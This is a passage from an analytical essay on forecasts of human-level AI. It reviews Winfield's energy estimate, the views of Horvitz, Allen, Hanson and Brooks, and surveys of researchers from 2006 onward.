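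The correction barely affects his argument, since the upper limit is at least 700 million times the lower one either way. The true figure lies somewhere between them, and Winfield thought nobody could say where. Humans evolved among plants, insects, predators and parasites that were also evolving, and it is almost certainly impossible to work out how many of them were necessary.

Winfield based his estimate for artificial evolution on a typical experiment of the time rather than on either limit. Researchers evolved a controller for a simple robot. The controller had about 100 artificial neurons, not far below the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. An ordinary workstation took about ten hours to simulate a population of 100 robots over 1,000 generations, using about 9,000 kilojoules. Winfield calculated the total energy as *E = gpe*, where *g* is the number of generations, *p* is the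 population size and *e* is the energy needed to simulate and test one candidate. In this experiment *g* × *p* was 100,000, so each candidate used 90 joules.

He then scaled up from the worm to a human. The worm has about 5,000 connections between its neurons, and a human brain has 10^14 to 10^15. Simulating a candidate with a brain as complex as a human's might therefore take 10^10 to 10^12 times the resources. He thought this estimate was probably too low, because a complex creature needs longer tests than a simple one.

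The paper stops short of a total. The better-known figure comes from Winfield's blog, in four steps:

- Simulating and testing one human-level candidate takes about 10^14 kilojoules, or 0.1 EJ.
- Allowing for the size of the population, the number of generations, other species evolving alongside and runs that fail, somebody would have to repeat this about 1,000,000 times. Winfield called that number very optimistic.
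- The total is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 EJ.
- At 539 EJ a year, this is about 186 years of all the energy people use, which he rounded to 200.

The first step is the doubtful one, because Winfield didn't show how he got 0.1 EJ. Multiplying 90 joules by his scale factors gives at most 0.00009 EJ, about a thousand times less. Longer tests could account for the difference, if each candidate needed a test a thousand times as long as the simple robot's. Or he may have started from the 9,000 kilojoules for the whole experiment, since multiplying that by 10^10 gives almost exactly his figure. The chart in his paper fits this explanation, because its scale for the energy used on one candidate starts at 1,000 kilojoules, far above 90 joules. In that case he counted the population and the generations twice, once in the first step and again in the second.

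The result is very sensitive to such choices. The table below shows the calculation with his own scale factors and two values for the number of candidates. The larger value, 400 million, is the number of hominids in his estimate for natural evolution, which assumes 1,000 individuals in each of 400,000 generations.

| Energy to test one candidate | Candidates tested | Total energy | Time to use it at the world's 2010 rate |
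|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 EJ, as Winfield stated | 1 million | 100,000 EJ | 186 years |
| 90 joules × 10^12 | 1 million | 90 EJ | 2 months |
| 90 joules × 10^10 | 1 million | 0.9 EJ | 15 hours |
| 90 joules × 10^12 | 400 million | 36,000 EJ | 67 years |
| 90 joules × 10^10 | 400 million | 360 EJ | 8 months |

None of these rows is a good estimate, because they are all based on short tests and leave out the energy needed to simulate a realistic environment. Winfield had long experience of simulated robots that stopped working when somebody built them, because the simulation had left out some detail. He found that each 1% improvement in a simulation's accuracy takes far more than 1% extra resources. He also thought that complex minds would evolve only within artificial ecosystems of many species, which nobody yet knew how to sustain. In one study he cited, researchers used 100 years of processor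 time just to evolve simple creatures that could move efficiently across ridged ice. These factors could push the total far above 200 years of the world's energy. The calculation makes it plausible that the energy needed is enormous, but it can't show whether it is 2 years' worth, 200 or 200,000.

The "200 years" is an amount of energy, and it would be a waiting time only if computers never became more efficient. If engineers cut the energy needed for each calculation by a factor of a thousand, the total would fall from 100,000 EJ to 100 EJ, about ten weeks of world energy use in 2010.

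More importantly, evolution was only one of the three routes to human-level AI that Winfield listed. The others were to design it and to reverse-engineer the brain. Researchers have since made most of their progress by training neural networks, which fits none of his three routes exactly. People design the network and its learning procedure, but not what it learns. Artificial evolution reveals only which candidates did better, whereas in training the computer works out how much each connection in a single network contributed to an error and adjusts all the connections to reduce it. Every example can therefore improve the whole network, and there is no need to simulate millions of rival brains. Large language models also learn from text that people have written, so they don't have to rediscover language or arithmetic.

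A computer system that drew one gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, for a year would use 0.03 EJ, about three million times less than Winfield's total. His calculation sets a limit only on artificial evolution, so it has no bearing on whether training can reach human-level AI.

### Winfield's later argument about energy

In 2019 Winfield repeated the 200-year figure and conjectured that simulating a complex system in any detail takes more energy than the system itself uses. For example, Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, burned about 170 Calories in a two-hour game. Winfield put AlphaGo's consumption at about 50,000 times that, which would require about 5 megawatts of power, but he gave no source for the figure.

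His other example was the roundworm. He estimated that simulating its nervous system takes 9 joules an hour, about 2,000 times what the living worm uses. But the 9 joules figure comes from his 2014 paper, where it referred to the simple robot. He seems to have divided the 90 joules for each robot by the ten hours of the experiment, although the computer spent only about a third of a second on each robot. The comparison with the worm is therefore not very informative.

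The conjecture may well be true of simulations, but it matters less for AI, because a machine can do a person's job without simulating the person. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with far less energy than a human does, and without copying how a human multiplies. Energy could still delay human-level AI if the definition includes cost. A machine that needed 5 megawatts to replace one worker might be as capable as the worker, but it wouldn't be cheaper, so it wouldn't count as HLMI in the surveys since 2016.

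Winfield doesn't seem to have published a new date since large language models came into wide use, so his forecasts rest on the AI of 2019 and earlier. At that time he could point out that every successful system was good at only one thing, such as playing chess or translating. That is no longer a fair description, since a single language model can translate, write programs and answer exam questions. These models still lack some of what he said a human-level machine would need, which included learning over several years, understanding meaning and context, having intentions and probably being self-aware. But the narrowness of earlier systems was his plainest evidence for a gulf between existing AI and human-level AI, and that evidence has weakened. His arguments about bodies and physical skill have weakened less. His most confident prediction, that robots won't be smarter than humans by 2029,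 is still open.

### The remark about centuries

Some writers say Horvitz thinks human-level AI may take centuries. This claim has no known primary source, so the wording, the date, and the question he was answering are all uncertain. Even if he said it, "may take centuries" could describe the late tail of a forecast with a much earlier median, as McCarthy's "five hundred years" did.

Horvitz has spoken mostly about how little anyone understands the mind. In 2008, as president of the AAAI, the main scientific association for AI, he commissioned a one-year study of the field's long-term future. One group of researchers looked at the near term, another at more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third at law and ethics. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. In Horvitz's account, the participants were optimistic about what AI would do for people, and each group also listed concerns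 for further study. He reported no forecast from them of when human-level AI would arrive.

Horvitz thought one meeting was too short for these questions, so in 2014 he proposed a longer programme to Stanford University. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a standing committee that would appoint a new panel every five years to assess AI and its effects, with Stanford keeping the reports in a public archive. The reason he gave for the hundred-year length was that he wanted a lasting institution that could keep looking ahead and build on its earlier reports, not that human-level AI would take a century. His questions for the panels included how well people had predicted advances in AI in the past.

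In the same memo he wrote that after decades of research "we have little genuine knowledge" of how the brain does its computing. He criticized the phrase "brain-inspired", which researchers were already using for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He thought such comparisons relied more on imagination and intuition than on knowledge of the nervous system. This is a good reason to doubt plans to build human-level AI by copying the brain, and to doubt dates based on estimates of how much computation the brain does. It is a weaker reason to expect a long wait in general, because people can train neural networks without knowing how the brain works.

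According to an undated summary of his lecture *AI Advances and Aspirations*, Horvitz also said that progress on AI had been slow and that people had a poor understanding of how human intellect arises from computation. But he said the field was at an inflection point, because computers, data and algorithms had all improved together. So he thought progress could speed up even while the mind remained largely a mystery.

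### Horvitz on danger

Horvitz was often reassuring about the dangers of AI, but he based this on how well he thought people would handle intelligent machines, not on the machines being centuries away. After he received a prize from the AAAI, he responded to warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quoted him on the prospect of people losing control of such machines: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to act early enough to prevent it. The same article reported that he believed machine intelligence would one day reach a human level of consciousness.

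He also took the danger seriously enough to want it studied. In the 2014 memo he asked how a dangerous superintelligence might arise and what research would make it less likely. Even if the fears proved unwarranted, he thought, studies could calm people by showing why. He later argued that such research would be worthwhile even if the chance of losing control was low, because the consequences would be so severe. But he expected the harm from delays in using AI, for instance in hospitals, to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised about it. None of these opinions implies a particular date for human-level AI, since people can be confident of controlling it or afraid of it whether they think it is close or two centuries away.

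### GPT-4 and after

In an interview for Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*, Horvitz recalled his early work on Bayesian networks, which represent a problem as a set of linked probabilities. Each part of such a network has a clear meaning, and he felt that researchers understood their systems from the foundations up. Neural networks came from a rival school, and he said that he and many colleagues were now surprised by how powerful those networks had become and found them mysterious in the same way as human minds.

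Horvitz's team was among the first at Microsoft to use OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the most powerful large language models. In March 2023 he and 13 colleagues published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long report on what it could do. They had tried it on a wide variety of problems. In one, a mother and her brother are arguing about vaccination at a Thanksgiving dinner, and a family member asks the model how to help. Its advice began with making sure that both of them knew they were loved, and Horvitz thought it was excellent. He told the interviewer that readers of the paper could almost see the team's surprise.

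The paper claimed that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of AGI. Columbia Engineering pointed out that the team based this on the model's results in standardised tests such as the bar exam and on its range of abilities, from simple drawing to complex programming. The team also said that GPT-4 could not do all human work and had no desires of its own. They suggested that a fuller AGI might need a different method from predicting the next word, which is how language models learn.

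Calling a system an early form of AGI is not a forecast of how long the complete form will take. GPT-4 later scored only 27% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. The team relied mostly on striking examples, which show that a system can do something at least once but not how reliably. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, so its researchers were hardly neutral judges. Still, Horvitz put his name to the claim that a general kind of intelligence had begun to appear in a machine. Anyone who quotes him as saying that human-level AI may take centuries should also mention that claim.

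In a February 2024 snapshot of the field, Horvitz and Tom Mitchell described an acceleration in innovation, due largely to deep learning. For more than a decade, they wrote, researchers made almost no progress on Switchboard, a test in which programs transcribe ordinary telephone conversations. Then in 2009 deep neural networks cut the error rate by an amount that surprised the whole community. A forecaster in 2008 who looked only at the previous ten years would have expected human performance on that test to be very far away. By 2024, AI had matched humans on seven well-known tests of this type. Success on such tests doesn't amount to general intelligence, as Winfield's example of chess shows, but the Switchboard history is a reason not to assume that a lack of progress will continue.

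Two months later, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Now, Later, and Lasting* that the next several decades might be a turning point for humanity, comparable to the industrial revolution. This is the closest Horvitz has come to giving a date in his recent writing, but it is about AI's effects on society, which could be that large without AI matching humans at everything.

Horvitz was more specific about what is missing in a talk at MIT on 29 October 2025. According to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025), he said that scientists had yet to answer many basic questions about the mind, such as where consciousness comes from and how people learn as they go along, by forming memories of events at particular times and places. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, come nowhere near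 learning this way. But Horvitz was impressed by how well language models form abstract ideas and apply them to new cases. He expected them to improve further with changes to their design and with scaling, which means using more computation, more data and larger models.

In the same talk he predicted that in 50 years "we'll see our current transformers as a Franklin stove", a metal-lined fireplace that Benjamin Franklin designed in the 1740s, useful in its day but now obsolete. He was predicting only that the technology of 2075 will make today's look primitive, not that human-level AI is 50 years away. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 would surely agree, because progress would continue after that, and someone who expects it in 2150 could agree too.

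The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) reported on a talk Horvitz gave at Stanford on 24 February 2026. He thought people would not fully understand the effects of AI on society for decades. He compared AI to steam power and electricity, which took decades to change how people lived and worked because organisations had to rearrange themselves around them. He expected the world still to be changing quickly in 20 years. These are forecasts of how long people will take to adapt, and they are compatible with human-level AI arriving before most of that adaptation has happened or long after it.

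Horvitz doesn't appear to have given a date for human-level AI either before GPT-4 or since, so it's impossible to establish whether he changed his mind about it. He did change how he described the pace. He had called progress slow, but by 2024 he was describing an acceleration that had surprised him. He used the word "inflection" in both periods, so it isn't evidence of the change. His opinion of how well people understand the mind seems to have hardly changed between 2014 and 2025. If that lack of understanding was ever his reason for expecting a wait of centuries, he still had that reason in 2025, but by then he had also seen machines become much more capable without anyone first gaining that understanding.

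## Paul Allen, Robin Hanson and Rodney Brooks on a wait of about a century or more, 2011 to 2026

Horvitz often said how little anyone understands the mind, but he never used this to estimate a date. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, came close. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), he and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that nobody can write the software for human-level AI without a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that this understanding will come slowly. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

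Two other sceptics expected a wait at least as long, for different reasons. Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's evidence, estimated how far AI had come in 20 years and extended the trend. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought people were mistaking progress on one part of intelligence for progress on the whole.

### Allen's complexity brake

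Allen and Greaves were arguing against Kurzweil, who had predicted in 2005 that the singularity would come around 2045. By singularity he meant the time when machine intelligence would be "infinitely more powerful than all human intelligence combined". That is a much harder target than human-level AI, which Kurzweil expected by 2029, so Allen's "end of the century" isn't strictly a date for human-level AI. But most of his reasons concern the software a machine would need to think like a person, so if they are right, human-level AI is a long way off too.

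AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, broke Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Faster computers only run today's programs faster, so somebody also has to write smarter programs. The three ways to do that are to learn enough about the brain to use it as a guide, to copy a brain, or to build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

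They objected to the first by pointing to what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and increasingly complicated theories to explain it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a technology blogger who sided with Allen, they wrote that "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know". Breakthroughs in brain science also come irregularly, and some force researchers to reconsider what they thought they had settled. Allen and Greaves accepted that the brain is finite and that the growth in complexity must end one day, but they didn't expect it to end in the foreseeable future.

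They thought the same brake would slow efforts to copy a brain. Even with a perfect scan, engineers would need to know how each part behaves to make the copy work, and scientists knew little about that.

Allen and Greaves thought AI researchers trying to build a mind from scratch had been working in the wrong order. A child learns general things about the world first and then adds specifics. Researchers had instead built systems with deep knowledge of narrow subjects and tried to combine them into something general. This had mostly failed, though Allen and Greaves saw some promise in Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They thought that success would take many more discoveries, including some "Nobel-quality theories", and that such discoveries don't come at an exponentially increasing rate.

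The brake may well exist, but progress need not slow down, because the amount of research also grows. If each advance takes twice as much work as the one before, and the field's capacity for work doubles every five years, advances keep arriving about every five years. With the same growth in capacity, they arrive about every three years if each takes 50% more work than the last, and about every eight if each takes three times as much. Estimating a date from this argument therefore requires knowing how fast the difficulty is rising, how fast research is growing and how many advances remain. Allen and Greaves gave none of these. AI Impacts concluded that they had offered too little support for anyone to evaluate their main claims, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with them.

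### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied the following week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book but apparently hadn't read it, since Allen's article cited only a 2001 essay and didn't respond to the book's arguments.

Kurzweil also said that Allen had misdescribed his plan, in a part of the reply that Hanson quoted in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*. Kurzweil wanted scientists to learn in detail how each type of neuron works, then find out how the brain's modules connect, and use this knowledge to guide the design of AI. He was looking for "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI", and was not proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it.

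This answers the charge that he hoped to copy a brain blindly, but it also concedes a good deal. If AI needs guidance from the brain, its progress depends partly on how fast people come to understand the brain, and Allen and Greaves doubted that this would happen quickly. So the two sides disagreed mainly about the speed of brain science.

Later developments fit neither account well. Researchers built today's language models without first working out how people think, and the neural networks behind them are only loosely inspired by biology. These networks descend from a highly simplified model of neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in the 1940s, not from the brain scans that interested Kurzweil. Allen's premise, that software with anything like human abilities has to wait for a deep science of cognition, has held up worst.

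His criticism of AI research has held up better. Companies now train a language model on text about almost everything and then adapt it to particular jobs, which is roughly the order in which Allen and Greaves said children learn. They were right about what was missing, but the change came within about a decade, without a new theory of the mind. Someone could still defend their conclusion by arguing that the remaining abilities, such as learning continuously from experience, do need such a theory. That may be true, but it is narrower than their 2011 claim.

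### Hanson's survey of progress

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI and looked at what had changed. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Hanson thought this was a good result on a very hard problem.

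Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that over the previous 20 years his own area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without speeding up noticeably. A few people at the conference who had also been in the field for 20 years roughly agreed. To get a date from this, divide the 20 years by the fraction covered:

- At 10% in 20 years, the whole journey takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, of which 180 remain.
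- At 5% in 20 years, it takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, of which 380 remain.

Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go and "maybe a great many centuries".

He went on asking experts he met until 2017. His list has 14 named people besides the unnamed ones at the conference. They were acquaintances, fellow speakers and people who came to his talks, so they are not a random sample of the field. Their answers varied enormously:

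| Expert and year | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | representing knowledge | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | human language | 20% | 80 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | computer-assisted training | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | constraint satisfaction | already past human level | none |
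| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | grasping with robot hands | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | human language | 10%, speeding up | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | explanations people can follow | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts calculated that these answers implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives this figure, because 5% progress in 20 years implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

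AI Impacts then compared this with a much larger set of answers. The researchers who surveyed machine-learning experts in 2016 had asked them how long they had worked in their subfield, and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. The same arithmetic gave much shorter waits:

| Group | People | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 years |
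| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

Hanson had suggested that experience might explain part of the gap, since he spoke only to people with at least 20 years in their field. Experience does seem to explain some of it, although eight people are too few to settle much. AI Impacts suggested that newcomers may overestimate the importance of recent results, or that progress may have sped up, so that a veteran's average includes many slow years that a newcomer's leaves out. Two-thirds of the people in the 2016 survey said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. The choice of subfields may also matter, because the 2016 survey covered only machine learning, while Hanson asked about areas such as analogy and knowledge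 representation.

### Does progress run in a straight line?

Hanson's calculation works only if progress is the same in every 20-year period. That seemed reasonable in 2012, when none of the people he asked had noticed any acceleration. But of the six people who commented on the pace between 2014 and 2016, four said it was rising. David Kelley, who worked on big data, saw the acceleration only in the two or three years before he answered, and Kautz and the roboticist Jeff Legault saw it in the previous five. Researchers were taking up deep learning during this period. In *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, AI Impacts wrote that only one expert had observed acceleration, but the table on the same page lists four.

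Percentages can also mislead when something grows exponentially. Someone who invests $1,000 at 10% a year and wants $1 million will have $100,000, a tenth of her goal, after about 48 years. If she assumed that the other nine-tenths would take nine times as long, she would expect to wait another 435 years, but she needs only about 24 more. If experts judge progress by how much machines can do, and ability grows in this way, they will report small percentages until shortly before machines reach human level.

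Computing power is one reason to expect something like this. If it doubles every two years, as it did for a long time after the Second World War, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. Hanson's experts were describing progress that researchers made during such growth. Extending their rate for 200 years assumes either that computing power will grow a thousandfold ten more times, by a total factor of 10^30, or that research will go just as fast without that growth. Neither assumption is plausible. Years are therefore a poor unit for measuring the remaining distance to human-level AI. This doesn't prove that it is close, because progress could slow if computers stop improving.

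Language provides a direct test of the extrapolation. At a constant rate, Cardie's answer implies that by 2026 the field would have covered about 33% of the distance that remained in 1993, and Kautz's implies 15% of the distance that remained in 1996. Language models now translate, write long documents and answer questions on almost any subject. They still make errors that people wouldn't, but it would be odd to say the field had covered only a third of that distance, let alone 15%. The extrapolation has failed for language, though it may be doing better in grasping, where machines had further to go.

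An expert who says "5%" must also have some idea of what 100% looks like. Hanson told people to judge their area as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, so that they wouldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well, but he couldn't show them the end point. In constraint satisfaction, where a program looks for values that obey a set of rules, anyone can compare a machine's solutions with a person's, but nobody has a comparable measure for analogy or explanation. Hanson later wrote that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". He meant this as a warning against excitement over new demonstrations, but it is an equally good reason to doubt the percentages behind his own estimate.

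The result also depends on how the subfields combine. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If every subfield has to reach it, the date depends on the slowest one, which Husfeldt's answer puts nearly 4,000 years away. But a single method might solve several subfields at once, in which case it is a mistake to project them separately. Large language models did this for translation, summarising and question answering, which separate groups of researchers used to work on with different programs.

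### Brain emulation and the year 2150

Hanson's estimate is shorter if people learn to emulate brains. To make an emulation, or "em", technicians would scan a person's brain in fine detail, model how each kind of cell responds to signals, and run the model on a computer. In 2017 Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain "within a century or so" if this worked, and in two to four centuries if it didn't.

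The difference comes from how much people have to understand. An ordinary AI programmer has to work out how to produce each mental ability. Someone who emulates a brain has to know how the cells behave, but not how billions of them together produce reasoning or speech, since the copy would inherit that organisation from the original. Hanson also thought the model could leave out most of the chemistry, because the brain processes signals in a way that tolerates small disturbances. He called himself a pessimist about brain science and expected a "long slow road to understanding brain organization", so emulation appealed to him. Allen and Kurzweil disagreed with him, since both thought engineers would have to understand much more than the cells.

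In 2014, Brooks said he would not believe that anyone could simulate the human cortex within 50 years until he saw a simulated brain of a simple worm produce all of the worm's behaviour. The test is sensible because, if modelling cells and their connections were nearly enough to emulate a brain, the 302-neuron roundworm should be among the first animals that researchers can emulate fully.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, Hanson still thought that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. His most recent published estimate seems to be in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated answer that mentions GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as then in the news. He gave a median of roughly 2150 and described his uncertainty as wide, but he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within 30 years and offered to bet on it.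 He thought emulation was slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

Hanson's median of 2150 is earlier than two to four centuries away, but that doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind. In 2017 he gave separate answers for a future with emulation and one without it, and a forecaster who thinks both are possible could well put the median between them.

One of Hanson's two new reasons was his own experience. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about some dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon outdo people at most kinds of thinking, and left for Silicon Valley. He later decided that demonstrations like these had appeared in every decade since 1950. This is a fair warning, but people would see the same false alarms whether human-level AI was ten years away or two hundred.

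Hanson's other reason was economic. The world pays far more for people than for machines, and far more for other machines and computers than for AI. He wrote that AI's share of this spending had long been very low and had risen very slowly, and that people should worry about being displaced once it gets high. This share is a better measure than a demonstration, because customers don't keep paying for something that fails at the job. But it may give little warning, because if it were 0.1% and doubled every year, it would still be under 2% after four years and would pass 50% after nine. How fast the share is rising is therefore much more informative than its size, and Hanson's observations about that speed predate the current generation of AI products.

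### Brooks on cats, hands and the Moon

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people worried because they had seen real advances in one aspect of AI and hadn't appreciated how much more a complete intelligence requires.

Brooks's example was a deep learning system that recognises cats. When a person identifies a cat in a photograph, we can safely assume that she knows many other things about cats, but the program might label photographs equally well without knowing any of them. Brooks said deep learning did little to teach a machine how a cat differs from a dog, or that cats and dogs are more like each other than like salamanders. It also didn't help the machine explain how it knew a fact, or work out what would follow if the fact were false.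 Someone who assumes that the program has a person's broader competence because it labels photographs well will greatly overestimate it.

He made the same point about his own products. A Roomba finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a patch of floor when it detects dirt rattling in its suction system. But it has no concept of people or of being in a house, and it treats a person as just another obstacle. Baxter, a factory robot from his later company Rethink Robotics, would stop moving its arm towards a box if it had dropped the part it was carrying, but it could not recognize that the person in its way might be the one who had trained it.

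Brooks thought the missing knowledge had to connect with the physical world. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a program's symbols come to refer to real things. Two large projects had tried to supply common sense directly. Doug Lenat's team wrote millions of logical sentences about the world by hand for Cyc, and Push Singh collected statements from volunteers online for Open Mind Common Sense. Other researchers found both useful, but neither produced a system with even a simple understanding of the world. Brooks said a machine that could defeat people would need that understanding, along with dexterous hands or similar tools and a deep understanding of humans. He expected building one to take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries".

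As evidence of how slow such work can be, he pointed out that people had been flying winged aircraft for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch like a bird. They did it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling, though faster computers helped. But by then aircraft had been carrying passengers across oceans for decades. A machine can likewise do most of the work that people value before it matches every human ability, so the flight example is much better evidence of a long wait for a machine with all human abilities than of a long wait for AGI under most definitions.

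In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, Brooks compared the AI research that began in 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expected this technology to transform the world, as aircraft did, but he compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Better aeroplanes will never get there, because wings need air. He argued that human-level AI will likewise require an invention that works on different principles, just as reaching the Moon required rockets.

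He added that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. A planet twice as wide as Earth, with the same density, would have twice the surface gravity, and today's chemical rockets might not reach orbit from it. On one four times as wide, they might never be enough. In the same way, people can't tell how hard human-level AI will be until they know what kind of technology it requires.

Brooks admitted that he started with his belief and then looked for an analogy to fit it. The analogy explains how a technology can improve a great deal without approaching a particular goal, but it doesn't establish that deep learning is such a technology or support a wait of more than a century. People flew the first powered aeroplane in 1903 and landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years later. If deep learning reached the equivalent of that first flight around 2010, the same interval leads to 2076, within the "seven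 decades" that Brooks thought too soon. His point about gravity makes the distance uncertain in both directions. A reader of the essay also objected that there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, while there may be many useful partial minds between today's AI and a human one, and researchers can learn from each of them.

### The 2017 panel

For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (June 2017), the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists, including Hanson and Brooks but not Allen, when computers would be as capable as the brain. Readers could compare Hanson's and Brooks's long timelines directly with shorter ones.

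| Panellist | Answer | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | by 2029 | 2029 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, neural network researcher | "soon" | none given |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | "a small number of decades seems credible" | none given |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | 20 to 50 years | 2037 to 2067 |
| Martine Rothblatt, transhumanist | in the 21st century | by 2100 |
| Robin Hanson, with brain emulation | "within a century or so" | by about 2117 |
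| Robin Hanson, without it | two to four centuries | 2217 to 2417 |
| Rodney Brooks | "well over 100 years", perhaps "many hundred" | after 2117 |

Schmidhuber answered "soon". Much like Kurzweil, he reasoned from the falling price of computing, which he said drops tenfold every five years. Bostrom agreed that hardware would match the brain before long, but he thought progress in algorithms was harder to predict, so his estimate could be far too early or far too late. Marcus made a narrower estimate than the others, of when machines could read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people. He thought this would need more powerful techniques than those of 2017.

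Brooks replaced "as capable as the brain" in the question with "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", so the published answers don't all refer to the same event. A machine might do every human job without being conscious, and there is no agreed test for whether it is. Adding consciousness made his target harder to reach and perhaps impossible to verify. He also included consciousness when he guessed that a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog would take 50 to 100 years.

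The change probably doesn't account for his whole disagreement with Kurzweil, though. Two questions later he wrote, without mentioning consciousness, that people won't have "intelligent computers like humans for well over 100 years". Around 2020 he also said that in surveys he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times as long as the second most pessimistic person does. That can't be literally true of this panel, where Hanson's answer without emulation was at least as long as his.

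### How Brooks's claims have held up

Brooks's claims about what deep learning can't do have held up poorly. Language models, which are built with deep learning, can explain how cats differ from dogs, why both are unlike salamanders, and what would follow if some fact about them were false. People still dispute whether the models understand what they write. But in 2014 Brooks described abilities that machines lacked, and machines now have at least a good imitation of several of them. They acquired it without hands and without anyone typing in the knowledge the way Lenat's team did.

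Brooks's warning about inferring competence from performance is still useful, because language models break the usual link between the two in new ways. A model may pass a hard professional exam and still fail at simpler work in the same field that a person who passed could nearly always do. But we can't tell from the warning how long these gaps will last. Brooks could correctly say in 2014 that recognising cats was only a small part of intelligence, and still be wrong about how quickly other parts would follow.

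Brooks has been more clearly right about the physical world. In 2014 he wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a broad knowledge of the world to a robot like the Roomba. Researchers are now trying, but the problem is still open. Robohub wrote in November 2026 that the new report from AI100, the hundred-year study that Horvitz proposed, listed embodied AI (AI that acts through a body) as one of the most inspiring open grand challenges. This problem matters a great deal for forecasts of full automation of labour, which includes plumbing and nursing, but very little for a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work.

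Several of Brooks's forecasts can't be checked for years. In 2014 he thought people would need to be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years (by 2044). In 1962 Good had also chosen a lizard as his milestone. Brooks has been quite hopeful about robots that don't need human-level intelligence. In 2017 he predicted that within 20 years most baby boomers would have robotic devices at home to help them stay independent. The youngest boomers will be about 73 in 2037.

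## What surveys of researchers found, 2006 to 2019

Surveys give some idea of what AI researchers in general expected, beyond the views of three well-known sceptics, Allen, Hanson and Brooks. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) identified 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI, starting with Michie's poll of 1972. Every group forecast fell after 2030. Most fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those made since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070.

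In these surveys, researchers mostly expected human-level AI to take decades. But the surveys asked different people about different events, and in one, a change of wording moved the forecast date from 2061 to 2138. Unless the table below says otherwise, its last column gives the year by which the group saw a 50% chance of the event happening.

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Event | Result |
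|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 (unknown) | machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 81% said over 50 years or never |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 (unknown) | a machine passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 (41%) | human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Four expert groups, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | machines do most professions | 2040 |
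| Fellows of the AAAI, 2016 | 80 (41%) | superintelligence | 92.5% said over 25 years or never |
| Machine learning authors, 2016 | 352 (21%) | machines do every task | 2061 |
| The same survey | a subset of the 352 | machines can do every occupation | 2138 |
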